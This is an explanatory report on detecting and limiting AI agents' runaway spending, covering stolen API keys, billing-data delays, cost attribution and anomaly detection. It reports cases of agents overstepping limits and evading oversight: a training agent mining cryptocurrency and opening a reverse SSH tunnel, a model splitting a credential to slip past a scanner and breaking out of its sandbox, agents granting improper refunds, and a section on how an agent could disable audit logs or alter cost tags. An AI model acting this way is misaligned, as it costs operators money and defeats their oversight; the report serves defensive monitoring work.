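Other thefts followed the same pattern. KPMG, the consulting firm, cites press reports of a three-person team in Mexico that usually paid Google $180 a month. Thieves used its key to run up more than $82,000 in 48 hours, about 7,000 times the normal hourly rate. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), researchers from Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant describe attacks that cost more than $100,000 in a day. One attacker made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second. The calls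 cost nearly a million dollars, almost $2 each.

Resale helps explain why stolen keys run up charges so quickly. The Google researchers found services that collect stolen keys and sell access to the models behind them. One, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and its subscribers can start spending a victim's money as soon as it adds a new key. Thieves who use a victim's machines to mine cryptocurrency run up charges more slowly. There may be a small warning before the heavy spending starts. One group tested keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, though a record of who used each key might have revealed the tests.

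Stolen access does not always produce a visible burst of spending. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and used it for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* puts the commercial value of that use at about $600,000, although a model developer had provided the credits for free. That averages about $28,600 a day, twice what the small agency lost in one day.

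METR's researchers regularly run large tests that consume huge numbers of tokens, so the thieves' use of its key was hard to distinguish from normal use. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that METR was used to seeing odd errors and rate limits, which restrict how fast a customer can make calls. Not every user could see on its dashboard which requests had hit those limits. The credits were free, so METR received no bill that might have raised questions, and it had no way to cap spending on the key. It has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

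Thieves can also spread their use of stolen keys over many accounts. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes an Amazon investigation into attackers whose own agents searched the Internet for exposed keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls they needed to find more keys. The article gives no figures for each victim's losses, but if the attackers divided their calls among hundreds of keys, the increase in spending on any one key could have been small enough to look like normal use on a busy day.

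## Why reviewing only the result or the final bill fails

Many of these faults would pass a review that looks only at the agent's work and its total cost. The argument against relying on such a review has three premises:

1. Many different spending trajectories lead to the same result and the same total.
2. Some of those trajectories contain waste, unauthorised purchases or resources left running.
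3. Stopping a fault saves most before the money is gone.

If faulty and healthy runs can look the same at the end, an operator who checks only the result will approve some faulty ones. Even an operator who finds every fault a month later loses money that live monitoring could have saved, if acting early saves the most. There is strong evidence that similar results can hide very different runs, but much less on how often successful runs hide wasted money.

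### Two runs that each cost $40

Suppose two agents each build and test a small website. Both succeed, and each has spent $40 by the time it finishes. One spent it all on tokens. The other spent $34 on tokens and $6 on three hours of a machine rented at $2 an hour, which it never removed.

| Time since the run ended | Total for the agent that rented nothing | Total for the agent that left a machine running |
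|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $40 |
| 1 day | $40 | $88 |
| 1 week | $40 | $376 |
| 30 days | $40 | $1,480 |

An operator who checks the website and the cost as soon as the runs end can't tell them apart. The monthly bill includes the difference as a charge for machines, but nothing links it to this run unless someone labelled the machine. If the company normally pays $50,000 a month for machines, the extra $1,440 raises that figure by less than 3 per cent. Listing the machines still running when the agent finishes would reveal the fault at once.

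Research on coding agents also shows that a result reveals little about the work behind it. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's patch (its set of code changes) after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each distinct patch, without showing the agent the results. The termination lag is the number of steps the agent takes after its first correct patch. An agent that stops at that patch gets the same score as one that continues for another 40 steps and keeps its fix intact.

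The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified. Each column is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't match exactly.

| Model | Step of first correct patch | Steps after it | Share of the run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The study counts steps rather than dollars, but later steps tend to cost more because the history is longer. Laguna's prompt grew by a median of 78 per cent between the first correct patch and the end of the run. A rough calculation from the medians suggests that the steps after that patch accounted for at least two thirds of the run's input tokens.

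Much of this extra work was checking that the fix worked, which the agent had to do itself because it could not see the benchmark's tests. Running tests and other checks took up 48 to 63 per cent of the steps after the first correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct patch, however, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one. Termination lag is an upper limit on what better stopping could save, since no real agent would know the moment its patch became correct.

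### One expensive run among 30,000

A large total can hide even an extreme fault. Suppose a company makes 30,000 runs a month at an average of $0.50, or $15,000 in total. One additional run gets stuck and costs $600, which is 1,200 times the average. It raises the bill by 4 per cent, to $15,600, and the average cost per run from $0.50 to $0.52. Even without a fault, the bill would be 3.3 per cent higher in a 31-day month than in a 30-day one, so a reviewer who compares monthly totals has little reason to investigate.

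If the stuck run was a retry loop like the one in the previous section, spending $14.40 an hour, it took almost 42 hours to reach $600. An alarm at $5, ten times the average, would have fired after 21 minutes, although some healthy runs might set it off too. Sorting the month's runs by cost would also have put this one at the top, but the company would need a record of each run's cost, which the total doesn't provide. By the end of the month, it would also have already spent the $600.

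### What successful runs can hide

Researchers have studied hidden faults mostly in customer service, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with flights or online orders. It scores the agent mainly on the outcome, such as whether the database ends up in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, also checked whether three models followed company policy, reported data accurately and respected the customer's wishes. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27 to 78 per cent of the successful runs involved at least one violation.

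Many of the violations were false statements to customers or breaches of policy, so these percentages do not estimate hidden overspending. GPT-5 was the judge for most of the checks, including those on its own runs, and the researchers also found faults in the benchmark. The rate also depends on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One common violation was sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which does not necessarily cost anyone money.

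Other reviews of agents' logs found mistakes with money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which covers 21,730 runs, describes agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. These sums would not appear in the agent's token costs, so to catch such errors, an operator also has to record the payments the agent makes.

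Kirgis and colleagues also compared agents on 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline that chose between them by score alone would have missed this difference.

Checking results can also mark good work as failed. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

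*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the open-source agent model ROME, describes a clearer case of unauthorised use. The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

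The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When the violations recurred, they compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had done things its tasks did not call for. It had diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency and, in another instance, had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, which can let an outside computer past a firewall.

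According to the technical report, the first signal came from security monitoring, and the behaviour had not shown up in the training curves. The report says mining raised operating costs but does not give an amount or duration. A spending monitor might also have missed the mining, because a machine rented by the hour costs the same whether it trains a model or mines cryptocurrency.

In model training, outcome supervision rewards a model only for its final answer, while process supervision also rewards individual steps. The choice between them affects what a model learns, whereas spend monitoring concerns what an operator can notice and stop while an agent is working.

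None of these studies measures how often agents leave machines running or buy things without permission. The evidence for unauthorized purchases comes from individual incidents, such as the DN42 case, which show that they happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

### When each action looks acceptable

Checking every action as it happens can miss a harmful sequence whose steps each pass. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a credential similar to a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when its program ran, so the whole token never appeared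 in what the scanner checked.

In another case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also read a project's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

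OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity, including a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no counts, and no outside group checked the test, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor works.

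OpenAI's incidents concerned access, but purchase limits have the same weakness. If a rule requires approval only for machines that cost more than $1 an hour, an agent can rent forty machines at 90 cents an hour each and spend $36 an hour without approval. To catch this, the operator has to add up the rentals while the agent is still making them.

### How much early action saves

If a fault costs r dollars an hour and would otherwise last T hours, stopping it at hour t saves

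r · (T − t).

Removing the forgotten $2-an-hour machine after one day instead of 30 saves $1,392 of the $1,440, while removing it after 29 days saves $48. When costs grow over time, as they do when an agent keeps adding sub-agents, the last hours are the most expensive, so early action saves an even larger share.

A provider may still forgive part of a bill, as AWS did in the DN42 case, but the customer can't count on it. A late review can also save money on future runs if it reveals a fault that would have recurred. For very short runs, this may be the only practical benefit of monitoring, because the run ends before anyone can act.

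*BAGEN* (2026) tested a simple form of early stopping. At each turn, the agent estimated whether it could still finish the task within its budget, and the program stopped the run if the agent judged that it could not. Across the models tested, this saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On one group of tasks, Search-R1, the saving was close to zero because the runs were short.

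The value of a success determines whether that trade is worthwhile. If 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail, the rule saves between $14 and $32 and loses between 1.6 and 4.2 successes. Even in the worst case, it saves $3.33 for each lost success, which is more than the $2 a success costs on average. An operator who can run the task again therefore saves money overall, while one who loses a $50 sale with each lost success ends up with less.

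Other systems use a separate monitor to predict failure. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) fixes the share of successful runs that the monitor may wrongly stop, then tries to catch as many failing runs as possible within that limit. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), this reduces token use by 14.6 to 20.4 per cent when the monitor wrongly stops 5 per cent of successful runs. The same paper examines whether such monitors detect failing runs or only difficult tasks. A monitor that detects only difficulty will tend to stop good runs on hard problems.

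The monitor also costs money, so token savings alone overstate the benefit. *StopLoss* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the cost per surviving success, including the monitor's charges and the effect of successes lost to early stopping. All three systems check for runs that will fail, so they might not stop an agent that is succeeding at an unreasonable price.

### Amazon's overruns

In late July 2026, the Financial Times reported several overruns that Amazon's senior engineers had described at a staff meeting that week. According to PYMNTS's account of the report, *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, the company had used Claude Sonnet to match details about authors with product listings on its online shop. The job cost $1.8 million, ran 860 per cent over budget and failed. Nobody detected the overspending for five months.

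If $1.8 million is the full cost, the budget was $1.8 million divided by 9.6, or about $187,500. Had the job spent evenly over five months, it would have cost about $12,000 a day and used up its budget on the sixteenth day. Someone acting on a single alarm at 100 per cent of the budget could then have saved more than $1.6 million. None of the reports includes a breakdown of the spending over the five months, so the job may have crossed its budget much later.

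The newspaper reported two smaller cases. A financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs. A project to speed up deliveries added $134,000, and Jacobs writes in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that staff took more than two weeks to catch it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* notes that these sums are small for a company with quarterly revenue above $181 billion. With the $1.8 million project, the total is about $2.5 million, or roughly 0.004 per cent of a month's revenue. Nobody would notice these overruns in Amazon's total costs.

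The reports contain very little about the monitoring in place. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* mentions "a lack of spending controls" and plans for automated guardrails. Jacobs adds that engineers want better real-time tracking of spending. But none of them specifies whether the matching job had an alert, so one may have gone unread or never existed. They also omit who received the job's cost figures, how often anyone reviewed them and what revealed the problem.

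The cause is also unclear. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* gives general examples of how a job can run up a large bill without crashing, such as getting stuck in a retry loop or running on a whole catalogue instead of a sample. It does not report that either happened at Amazon. Amazon's job may not have used an agent, since an ordinary program could have sent each listing to the model in turn.

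Amazon responded that the cases were small, isolated examples of teams learning to use a new technology. The matching job is still good evidence that finding out late is expensive. It does little to show that results hide overspending, because the result was bad too. Someone who had checked a sample of the matches in the first month might have stopped the job without looking at its cost.

### When staff inflate their spending

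A measure of AI use had already proved misleading at Amazon, where employees had built a leaderboard called KiroRank that ranked staff by their use of AI tools. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which relays another Financial Times report, some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to use more tokens and climb the ranking. Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, and one of them had done so after managers complained that they were not using AI enough.

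Amazon shut the leaderboard down on 29 May 2026. It said the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging staff to use AI, while employees told 404 Media they suspected it was closed because of the cheating and the cost. Amazon told Lichtenberg, for *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026), that KiroRank was a trial version that only some employees used, and that the company discourages measuring developers' productivity by token counts.

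Lichtenberg connects the episode to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. The token counts could be accurate without showing whether the work was needed. If low spending were rewarded instead, staff might tell agents to skip tests or charge the work to another team's account. A baseline built from such records would treat padded or hidden spending as normal.

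### The case for reviewing results

Even when an agent produces a sound result at an affordable price, its operator has reason to care about charges that continue after the run, purchases nobody approved and waste that will recur in later runs. Without these concerns, an operator may reasonably accept the result without asking how the agent reached it. Kirgis and colleagues consider this objection in the case of benchmarks and reply that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success came from skill or from a lucky shortcut. Their reply has less force for an operator who already uses the agent for real work, because the result is what that operator wanted.

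Only the result shows whether money was well spent. An agent that gives up after one step spends little but achieves nothing. The coding studies showed that higher spending doesn't guarantee better work either, so an operator can't infer quality from cost. For example, Cim and colleagues counted extra checking steps. The spending record shows what those steps cost, but someone has to examine the code and the tests to decide whether the checking was worthwhile.

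Reviewing results can also be much cheaper than reading everything an agent did. Suppose each of the 30,000 monthly runs leaves a log of 50,000 tokens. At the input prices in the first section, Opus 5.5 would cost $6,000 a month to read every log once, ten times the cost of the stuck run. Haiku 5.5 would cost $150, though it may miss more. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still review logs competently, because looking for a particular behaviour in a finished log is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

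Operators could also improve the check of results by requiring that the agent leave no machines running, stay under a set cost and buy nothing outside an approved list. That would catch the forgotten $2 machine as soon as the run ended. But a check at the end can't stop a run that never finishes, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent might find.

A spending record is much smaller than a full log, so a simple program can compare all 30,000 runs with a baseline while they are running. It can pass the few unusual ones to a person, who can read their logs and decide whether the work justifies the cost.

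## Where spending data come from and how late they arrive

A monitor can compare a run with its baseline only if the spending data arrive before the run ends. Each paid action leaves several records, which appear at different times and contain different details. The earliest records count tokens or list actions without giving a price. The invoice gives the exact amount owed, but it arrives after the billing period ends.

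### The records of one model call

When an agent calls a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, the reply includes a count of the tokens used, which the agent's program can save in a trace, a step-by-step record of the run. AWS records the call in its audit log, CloudTrail. Later it calculates the charge, adds it to the customer's billing data and includes it in the monthly invoice. Some providers also make a quick estimate of the cost before they have fully processed it, and the table includes Google's estimate.

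| Record | Delay | Precision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count returned with the call | None once the reply arrives | Tokens of each type | Prices, rented machines, calls by other programs |
| Agent's trace | Depends on the operator's software | Tokens for each step and agent | Prices, any step the program fails to record |
| Audit log | About 5 minutes on average at AWS | Each logged action and who took it | Prices, actions the customer has not chosen to log |
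| Early estimate | Shorter than for billing data, but Google gives no figure | List price of one service in one project | Discounts, credits, services without an estimate |
| Processed billing data | Up to 24 hours or more at AWS, 8 to 24 hours at Azure, about a day or more at Google | Dollars by service, with finer detail as an option | The run behind a charge, unless the customer has set up a way to identify it |
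| Invoice | After the billing period ends | Amount owed | The course of any single run |

### Token counts and traces

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity, is developing common names for the data in traces, the records of an agent's work. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lets these records include the agent's name, the conversation, the model and the numbers of input, output and cached tokens. It has no field for the price, so a monitor has to multiply the token counts by the provider's rates to get the cost.

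A monitor that ignores caching can badly overstate the cost of input, because OpenTelemetry recommends including cached tokens in the input count. In round 100 of the first section's example, nearly all of the 200,000 input tokens come from the cache, so the input costs about 5 cents on Opus 5.5. A monitor that applied the ordinary input rate to the whole count would record 80 cents, about 16 times the actual cost.

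The input count may also be missing, since the conventions ask only for a "best effort" to fill it in. The conventions are also still under development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Operators who rely on the field names should check them after each software update, because a renamed field could make spending appear to fall to zero.

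Even a complete trace covers only the agent's own activity. It omits calls that a thief makes elsewhere with a copied key and machine charges that build up after the run ends.

### Audit logs

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers logs about five minutes after an action on average, but this time isn't guaranteed. AWS says each entry records who made the request, which service they used, what they did and with what settings. When an agent rents a machine, the settings include the machine type, so a monitor can look up the hourly price and estimate the cost long before the charge appears on the bill. The $55.04-an-hour machine in the first section would have cost less than $5 after five minutes and $1,321 after a day.

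The log contains the request that started a machine, but no entry for each hour it runs. To estimate the running total, the monitor has to keep a list of machines that have started and not yet stopped. CloudTrail also occasionally delivers the same event twice, so the monitor has to remove duplicates, which share an event ID. Otherwise it could count one rented machine as two.

By default, a CloudTrail trail (the setting that determines which events AWS delivers) leaves out what AWS calls data events, which include paid actions such as reading a stored file or running a small program on AWS's Lambda service. Customers can log these events for an extra charge. An agent could therefore spend money running a Lambda program thousands of times without leaving any trace in the default log.

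The console's event history also shows only one Region at a time. An operator who checked only the usual Region would miss a machine the agent had rented in another. A trail can cover every Region, including any that AWS adds later.

A lack of new CloudTrail log files may mean that nobody has taken any action, or that the customer has configured the storage location wrongly and the files can't be delivered. To tell the two apart, an operator could have a separate program perform a harmless, logged action every few minutes and raise an alarm if the entry doesn't arrive.

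### Estimates, billing data and invoices

Google calculates early estimates for certain services to enforce spend caps sooner. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that these estimates use list prices and leave out savings and credits. A customer with a 30 per cent discount would therefore see an estimate of $100 for usage that costs $70. The estimates appear in the budget display but not in the cost reports. Actual costs usually reach the reports within a day but sometimes take longer.

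AWS says that cost data can take up to 24 hours to appear in Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing and analysing costs. An answer on AWS's support forum, *How long does AWS Cost Explorer take to update all data*, quotes a warning from the user guide that some data may take longer. It adds that AWS's billing day follows Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In its example, the billing day of 1 March ends on the morning of 2 March in Australia, and the data for that day may be incomplete until the morning of 3 March. A charge from the start of that billing day could therefore take 48 hours to appear in a complete daily total.

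AWS Budgets, which sends alerts when spending passes a set amount, adds its own delay to that of the billing data it reads. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that customers may exceed a threshold before they receive the alert. The billing data may change less often, since AWS promises only at least one update a day.

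Cost data for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, are typically available within 8 to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*. Microsoft updates the estimated charges for the current billing period six times a day and usually closes the period within 72 hours of its end, but sometimes later. Budget alerts could take up to four more hours to process after new data arrived, according to Microsoft's *Azure Cost Management updates September 2019*, although that figure may have changed since.

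Recent billing data can be incomplete as well as late. If only half of yesterday's charges have arrived, a day of doubled spending looks normal. Vantage, which sells cost-tracking software, therefore hides the latest two days by default, as its *Provider data refresh* explains. This prevents false readings, but it also means customers cannot use the default view to stop a fault on the day it starts.

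Cost Explorer can break down the past 14 days by hour for an extra fee, which AWS's *Estimating cost for Cost Explorer hourly granularity* puts at $0.003 a month for one machine running all the time. Hourly figures let an operator work out when a fault began, but they do not arrive any sooner than less detailed data.

The amounts can also differ between records. Microsoft's cost display rounds to the nearest cent, so a call that costs $0.004 appears as zero, while its API gives eight decimal places. In one Microsoft example, the price of a service rises from $86 to $100 a unit on 1 January. For some types of account, the cost display then values December's usage at $100 a unit, although the invoice uses $86. AWS groups some charges differently in different records. For example, the invoice combines data transfer costs into one item, while Cost Explorer divides them among services, according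 to AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*.

An operator also can't use billing data to confirm that a fault is over. Azure's data include machines that the customer has already deleted, so a recent charge does not prove that a machine is still running. To check, the operator needs a list of current machines.

### How delay turns into money

At a constant burn rate, the delays determine the exposure:

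exposure = burn rate × (data delay + time between checks + response time).

In the worst case, a charge appears in the record just after a check, so the monitor doesn't find it until the next one. On average, the wait is half the time between checks. The response time runs from the alarm until a person or program stops the spending.

The formula assumes that the first faulty charge sets off the alarm. If the alarm goes off only after the fault has cost A dollars, the exposure increases by A. A fault that spends b dollars an hour takes A / b hours to reach that amount, which adds b × A / b = A dollars to the exposure.

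The table applies the formula to the DN42 agent's average spending of about $272 an hour, with assumed times for checks and responses. The 12 hours in the third row is the longest usual gap between AWS Budgets updates.

| What the operator monitors | Data delay | Time between checks | Response time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log, by day | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | $136 |
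| Audit log, at night | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 hours | $2,244 |
| Billing data, moderate delay | 8 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | $5,712 |
| Billing data, full day's delay | 24 hours | None | None | $6,528 |

The last figure is nearly the whole DN42 bill. Even an operator who reacted instantly to day-old data would have saved nothing, because the agent ran for only 24 hours. The second row shows that fast data don't help if the operator sleeps through the alarm.

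According to InfoQ, teams that set alarms on machine launches catch a runaway agent when it acts, while teams that set them on spending catch it "at invoice time". That is fair for the DN42 case but too strong for slower faults. The forgotten $2-an-hour machine in the previous section would cost $48 a day, so an operator monitoring only billing data could still avoid most of the $1,440.

The largest of the three times is usually the one worth reducing. With data 24 hours old, checking every minute instead of every hour saves less than $270 at the DN42 rate. Shortening the data delay can save much more, but the provider may charge for it. Snowflake, a cloud database company, lets customers reduce the delay before usage appears in a budget to one hour, but this setting increases the budget's computing costs (*Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently*, 2025).

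### When the rate is still rising

The formula underestimates exposure if the operator applies the rate in the latest data to a fault that is still growing. Suppose the DN42 agent had added one identical set of machines at the start of every hour, and each set cost b dollars an hour. The total cost would grow like the input tokens in the first section, reaching b · n(n + 1) / 2 after n hours. Multiplying the first hour's rate by n would give only n · b, so the actual exposure would be (n + 1) / 2 times the estimate.

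Each set would have had to cost about $21.77 an hour for the bill to reach the actual $6,531 in 24 hours. With a total delay of six hours, the formula gives $131 at the first hour's rate, but the agent would have spent $457. With a delay of 24 hours, the formula gives $522, but the actual bill was $6,531.

Costs grow faster when a fault multiplies, as when sub-agents start more sub-agents. If the hourly spending rate doubles each hour, six hours cost 63 times as much as the first hour, compared with six times at a constant rate. For a cautious estimate, an operator can use the highest rate the fault could reach before it stops, such as the rate at the account's limit on the number of machines.

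### Finding out which agent spent the money

An alarm on a shared account shows that spending has risen, but not which agent to stop. A company can solve this by giving each agent its own cloud account under the company's main one, as InfoQ recommends. Every charge in that account then belongs to that agent, including charges for unlabelled machines and for calls made with its stolen key. The bill still doesn't separate the agent's runs.

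Customers can divide the spending further with tags, which are labels such as "project: support" that they attach to a machine or other resource and that then appear in the cost data. On Azure, a tag does not apply to past charges. If an agent rents a machine without a tag and someone adds one the next morning, the first night's cost stays untagged. Some Azure resources do not support tags, and a machine does not take on the tags of its group by default, although customers can turn on a setting that copies them into the cost data.

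Tags on machines do not help with model calls, because the agent does not own the model. Until 2026, Bedrock costs for everyone who shared an account could appear as a single line, and the customer had to match the audit log with the bill by hand to divide them. AWS's *Track Amazon Bedrock Costs by Caller Identity with IAM Principal-Based Cost Allocation* describes how AWS now records the identity behind each call and, if the customer turns on the option, lists costs by identity in a detailed billing report.

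AWS's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* gives an example with two users. Alice's calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.069 for input and $0.214 for output, while Bob's calls to Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.198 and $0.990. Without the breakdown, the customer would see only the $1.47 total and not know that Bob had spent about four times as much as Alice.

This breakdown fails if all the calls pass through a gateway, a shared program between a company's agents and the model provider, because AWS then records the gateway's identity for every call. To avoid this, the gateway can request temporary credentials for each user or agent and give each session a name, which AWS copies into the billing report. A new session name for each run would let the company add up that run's cost.

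The run's name should not also be a tag, because AWS advises customers to use tags that have few possible values, such as a department. Thousands of different values clutter Cost Explorer and enlarge the reports. New tags take 24 to 48 hours to appear after the customer activates them, so an operator should set them up before an agent starts work. In August 2026 AWS extended the breakdown to calls through the bedrock-mantle endpoint (*Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, 2026). Customers who use several endpoints need to check that the breakdown covers them all.

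A run with several agents also needs an identifier they all share. Suppose a main agent spends $0.40 and starts three sub-agents, which spend $1.10, $0.90 and $1.60. If the monitor treats these as four separate runs, a $2 alarm never fires. If every record includes the same conversation identifier, the monitor can add up the costs to get the run's total of $4.

Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires this identifier on every record in a conversation and advises giving each agent a unique name. OpenTelemetry recommends that software include the identifier when it is readily available, so some sub-agents' records may lack it. A monitor should total the costs of such records separately and raise an alarm if that total grows.

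Operators can find missing records by comparing the traces with the bill. If a day's traces add up to $180 and the provider charged $260 for model calls, the remaining $80 may come from calls the software did not record, an error in the price calculation or a stolen key. Because billing data arrive later than traces, the comparison is better for checking the traces than for stopping a fault.

### Keeping the records out of the agent's control

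An agent should not be able to change the records that the operator uses to monitor it. This is a precaution, since no agent altered its own cost data or alarms in the incidents described earlier. But OpenAI's model did get around a scanner that blocked its work, and an agent could treat a spending alarm as a similar obstacle. Even without tampering, if the same program runs the agent and writes the only cost record, a bug in that program can both cause overspending and hide it.

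The fastest record, the token count, is the easiest for an agent to change. The provider counts the tokens, but the agent's program usually saves the count, often on a machine where the agent can edit files. A gateway on another machine can save the counts instead. If the gateway also holds the access keys, the agent can't call the model without going through it. Billing data are much harder for an agent to change, because the provider produces them, but they arrive later. The audit log is especially useful for monitoring rented machines, because AWS writes it and it arrives within minutes.

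An agent with full access to an AWS account, like the one on DN42, could turn off CloudTrail's deliveries or delete the trail. AWS would still keep the last 90 days of account activity in the event history, but a monitor that relied on the deliveries would receive nothing. The operator can withhold the permissions to change trails and their storage, and can require an extra authentication step before anyone deletes a log file. CloudTrail also lets customers check whether anyone has changed a log file since its delivery, although the check can't restore lost entries.

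Budgets need similar protection. In AWS, a company's main account can create a budget that tracks an agent's account, and the agent's account can't even view it without permission. Google has a separate permission for configuring spend caps, and an agent has no reason to hold that permission.

Tags are harder to protect. On Azure, contributor access to a machine includes permission to change its tags, so an agent with that access could move its costs to another project. *Amazon Bedrock inference cost granularity based on IAM*, a post on AWS's support forum, warns that Bedrock cost reports become unreliable if users can set their own cost tags when they make a request. When people log in through a company's identity system, AWS's solution is to have that system sign the tags so that users can't alter them. For agents, the gateway can choose the tags and session name. An agent that requested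 its own credentials could give a new run the name of an old one.

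## Statistical detection of abnormal spending

With reliable records, a program can compare an agent's current and past spending and flag what looks abnormal. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing Cloud Cost Anomalies*, a practitioners' guide, divides this work into estimating what is normal, predicting the next value and checking whether the actual value falls outside the predicted range. The operator also has to choose which figure to track beforehand and find the cause of each alarm afterwards.

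### Choosing what to measure

An operator can track cost per hour, per run or per completed task. Suppose the support agent in the twenty-dollar example normally handles 25 tickets an hour at 6 cents each.

| Situation | Tickets per hour | Cost per ticket | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 25 | $0.06 | $1.50 |
| A holiday sale triples demand | 75 | $0.06 | $4.50 |
| A faulty tool doubles the work on each ticket | 25 | $0.12 | $3.00 |

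An alarm set at $4 an hour would fire during the sale and miss the fault, whereas one set at 10 cents a ticket would catch the fault without firing during the sale. The FinOps Foundation uses a similar example of a holiday sale to argue for tracking the cost of serving each customer.

Cost per task stays normal if the agent answers the same ticket repeatedly and each answer counts as a completed task. Only cost per hour would show a machine that keeps running after the last task. Cost per run is best for finding a single stuck run, as long as the monitor updates the total during the run. Most operators will need more than one of these figures.

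A large change in one part of the spending can also be hard to see in the total. If an agent spends $190 a day on model calls and $10 on storage, and the storage cost quadruples, the total rises by only 15 per cent. The FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Management* therefore recommends checking subcategories, such as each service or project, as well as the total.

### Estimating a baseline with daily and weekly cycles

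A simple baseline is the average daily cost over the last seven days. The alarm fires when today's cost is more than three standard deviations above this average. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far values typically lie from their average. The FinOps Foundation warns that this rule might give a false alarm every Monday if spending drops at weekends.

An alarm based on the previous seven days' spending can miss a large increase at the weekend. Suppose an agent costs $100 on each weekday and $40 on each weekend day. Any seven days in a row average about $83, with a standard deviation of about $29, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average triggers at about $171. Weekend spending could quadruple to $160 a day without triggering it. The usual rise to $100 on Monday can't trigger it, because the seven-day window already contains the same amount from the previous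 Monday, and no value in a set of seven can be more than about 2.3 standard deviations above the set's average. The same is true of any weekly pattern that repeats exactly.

The remedy is to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, which requires 168 baselines, one for each hour of the week. As a rule of thumb, the FinOps Foundation recommends at least two full cycles of data, but two weeks provide only two values for each hour, too few to estimate a standard deviation. A practical compromise is to estimate a typical level for each hour of the week, subtract it from the spending observed in that hour, and estimate a single standard deviation from all the differences.

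Detecting a monthly pattern requires at least two months of data. Potham, Zargham and Yadalam, of the software company Harness, compared several forecasting methods on the daily costs of the company's own test machines from January 2021 to June 2022. Auto ARIMA had the lowest average error but failed to predict the peaks in data that jumped on the first of each month, so an alarm that relied on it would probably have fired every month. The researchers concluded that no single method suited all their cost data.

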